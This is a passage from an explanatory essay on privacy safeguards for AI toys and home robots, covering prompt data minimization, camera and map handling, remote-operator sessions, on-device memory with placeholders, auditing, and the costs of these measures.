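The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. They took real messages to chatbots and searched for the version of each that revealed the least while still producing an equally good answer. Each sensitive detail could be kept, made vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or replaced with a placeholder. On open-ended messages, GPT-5 could answer equally well with 85.7% of the details replaced by placeholders, compared with 19.3% for a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

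This complicates the case for on-device processing, because the small models that fit in a toy may need more personal details to work well, though those details would stay in the toy. A small model also may not be good at removing details before a message goes to a larger one, since even large models were poor at predicting which details they could do without. They tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. The test messages were typed by chatbot users, so a toy maker would need to repeat the test with children's questions.

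### Robots that need cameras, maps and remote help

A robot that moves around a home can't always switch off its camera, because it may need the camera to avoid the stairs. A light wired to the camera's power would be on whenever the robot moved, and people would soon ignore it.

The maker can instead run navigation on a separate processor that has no network connection and passes only positions and obstacle warnings to the rest of the robot. An auditor would check the wiring and the messages between the two parts. For simpler robots, bump sensors and distance sensors may be enough. An auditor can test whether the camera is necessary by covering it and seeing whether the robot still finds its way.

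A map needs much less data than pictures. A home of 100 square metres, divided into 5-centimetre squares, has 40,000 squares, so a map that uses one bit per square to mark obstacles takes up 5 KB. A tight budget would therefore block ordinary photographs, but a small thumbnail could still fit, so the auditor has to read these messages too. A map also reveals the layout of a home, so it should stay on the robot unless a feature needs it elsewhere.

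Auditors need to take similar care with promises to send only a description of an image, by testing difficult cases as well as easy ones. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a camera app sent the position of a person's body instead of a picture. When the software couldn't work out the position, which happened with 16.8% of the test images, the app sent a cropped picture of the person.

Remote operators are a harder problem. An employee who steers a stuck robot through its camera sees the home, and no attested program can stop them from remembering it or photographing their screen. The maker can limit when this happens by requiring someone in the home to press a button that powers the video transmitter and a light for ten minutes. The robot could also blur faces before sending the video.

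Video at one megabit a second would use 75 MB in a ten-minute session. The maker can set a separate data cap for these sessions and keep the ordinary daily cap small, so that video sent at any other time would quickly exceed it. These measures would rule out secret sessions but not misuse by an operator during a permitted one.

### Memory as a selling point

Many buyers want a toy that remembers their child, so a maker can't simply promise that it will forget everything. The maker also defines the toy's purpose. Bruno hardly needs last month's conversations to answer questions, but almost any detail might seem necessary if its purpose is to be a lifelong friend. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of things the memory lets Bruno do, then test each one separately.

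Bruno, a toy bear, can store its memory on the device as a list that parents can read and edit. When a child mentions her goldfish, Plimbolo, the bear can replace the name with "[PET]" before sending the text to a server, then restore the name in the reply. Zhou and colleagues restored placeholders this way in their tests. An auditor with the keys to decrypt the bear's messages could confirm that the name never leaves the bear.

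The server would still receive the detail that a child has a goldfish, and repeated details could link conversations even without names. A memory kept only in the bear is lost if the bear breaks. The maker could offer a backup encrypted with a key that only the parents hold and a factory reset that destroys the key inside the toy.

### What it costs

The cheapest measures are also some of the strongest. A switch and a light cost little compared with a $99 toy, and an auditor can check the design by opening only a few units. Cutting the microphone's power also saves a little battery. The main drawback is that a child has to press a paw instead of calling the bear's name.

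Running a language model in the toy takes much more computing power, but the battery drain depends on how long the toy talks. Suppose the bear has a 10 watt-hour battery and the model draws 5 watts. Twenty minutes of conversation would use 1.7 watt-hours, about a sixth of a charge, while running the model for 14 hours would use 70 watt-hours, or seven full charges. Battery life is therefore a fair objection to processing everything the toy hears, but a weak one to answering a child's questions on the device. The toy would still need a faster chip, which would raise its price, and a smaller model would probably give worse answers and might be less reliable at avoiding unsuitable topics.

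Jin and colleagues' hub cost about $100 in parts, as much as some AI toys, though one hub could serve every device in a home. Attested servers are harder for a small company, which couldn't build its own as Apple did. It could rent them, since Apple notes that Intel and Amazon's cloud business already offer forms of attestation, but it would then have to pay someone to inspect the software after every important change.

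Makers may also object that publishing their software would help competitors. That is a reasonable concern for the language model and the toy's personality, which took money to develop. But auditors mostly need to see the code that handles the microphone, storage and network connection, which is rarely what makes a toy sell. The maker could publish that code and keep the rest secret, in a separate part of the system without network access. If the secret part has to run on a server, an independent laboratory could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and sign the measurement of the version it examined. Parents would then have to trust the laboratory, but they wouldn't have to rely on the maker's word alone.

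For a simple talking bear, the best value is probably a paw switch that cuts the microphone's power, a light on the same circuit, readable messages and a small daily cap. Attested servers and short-lived keys make more sense for a toy that sends children's voices to the cloud, because outsiders can't use the cheaper measures to check what happens to a recording after it reaches the server.
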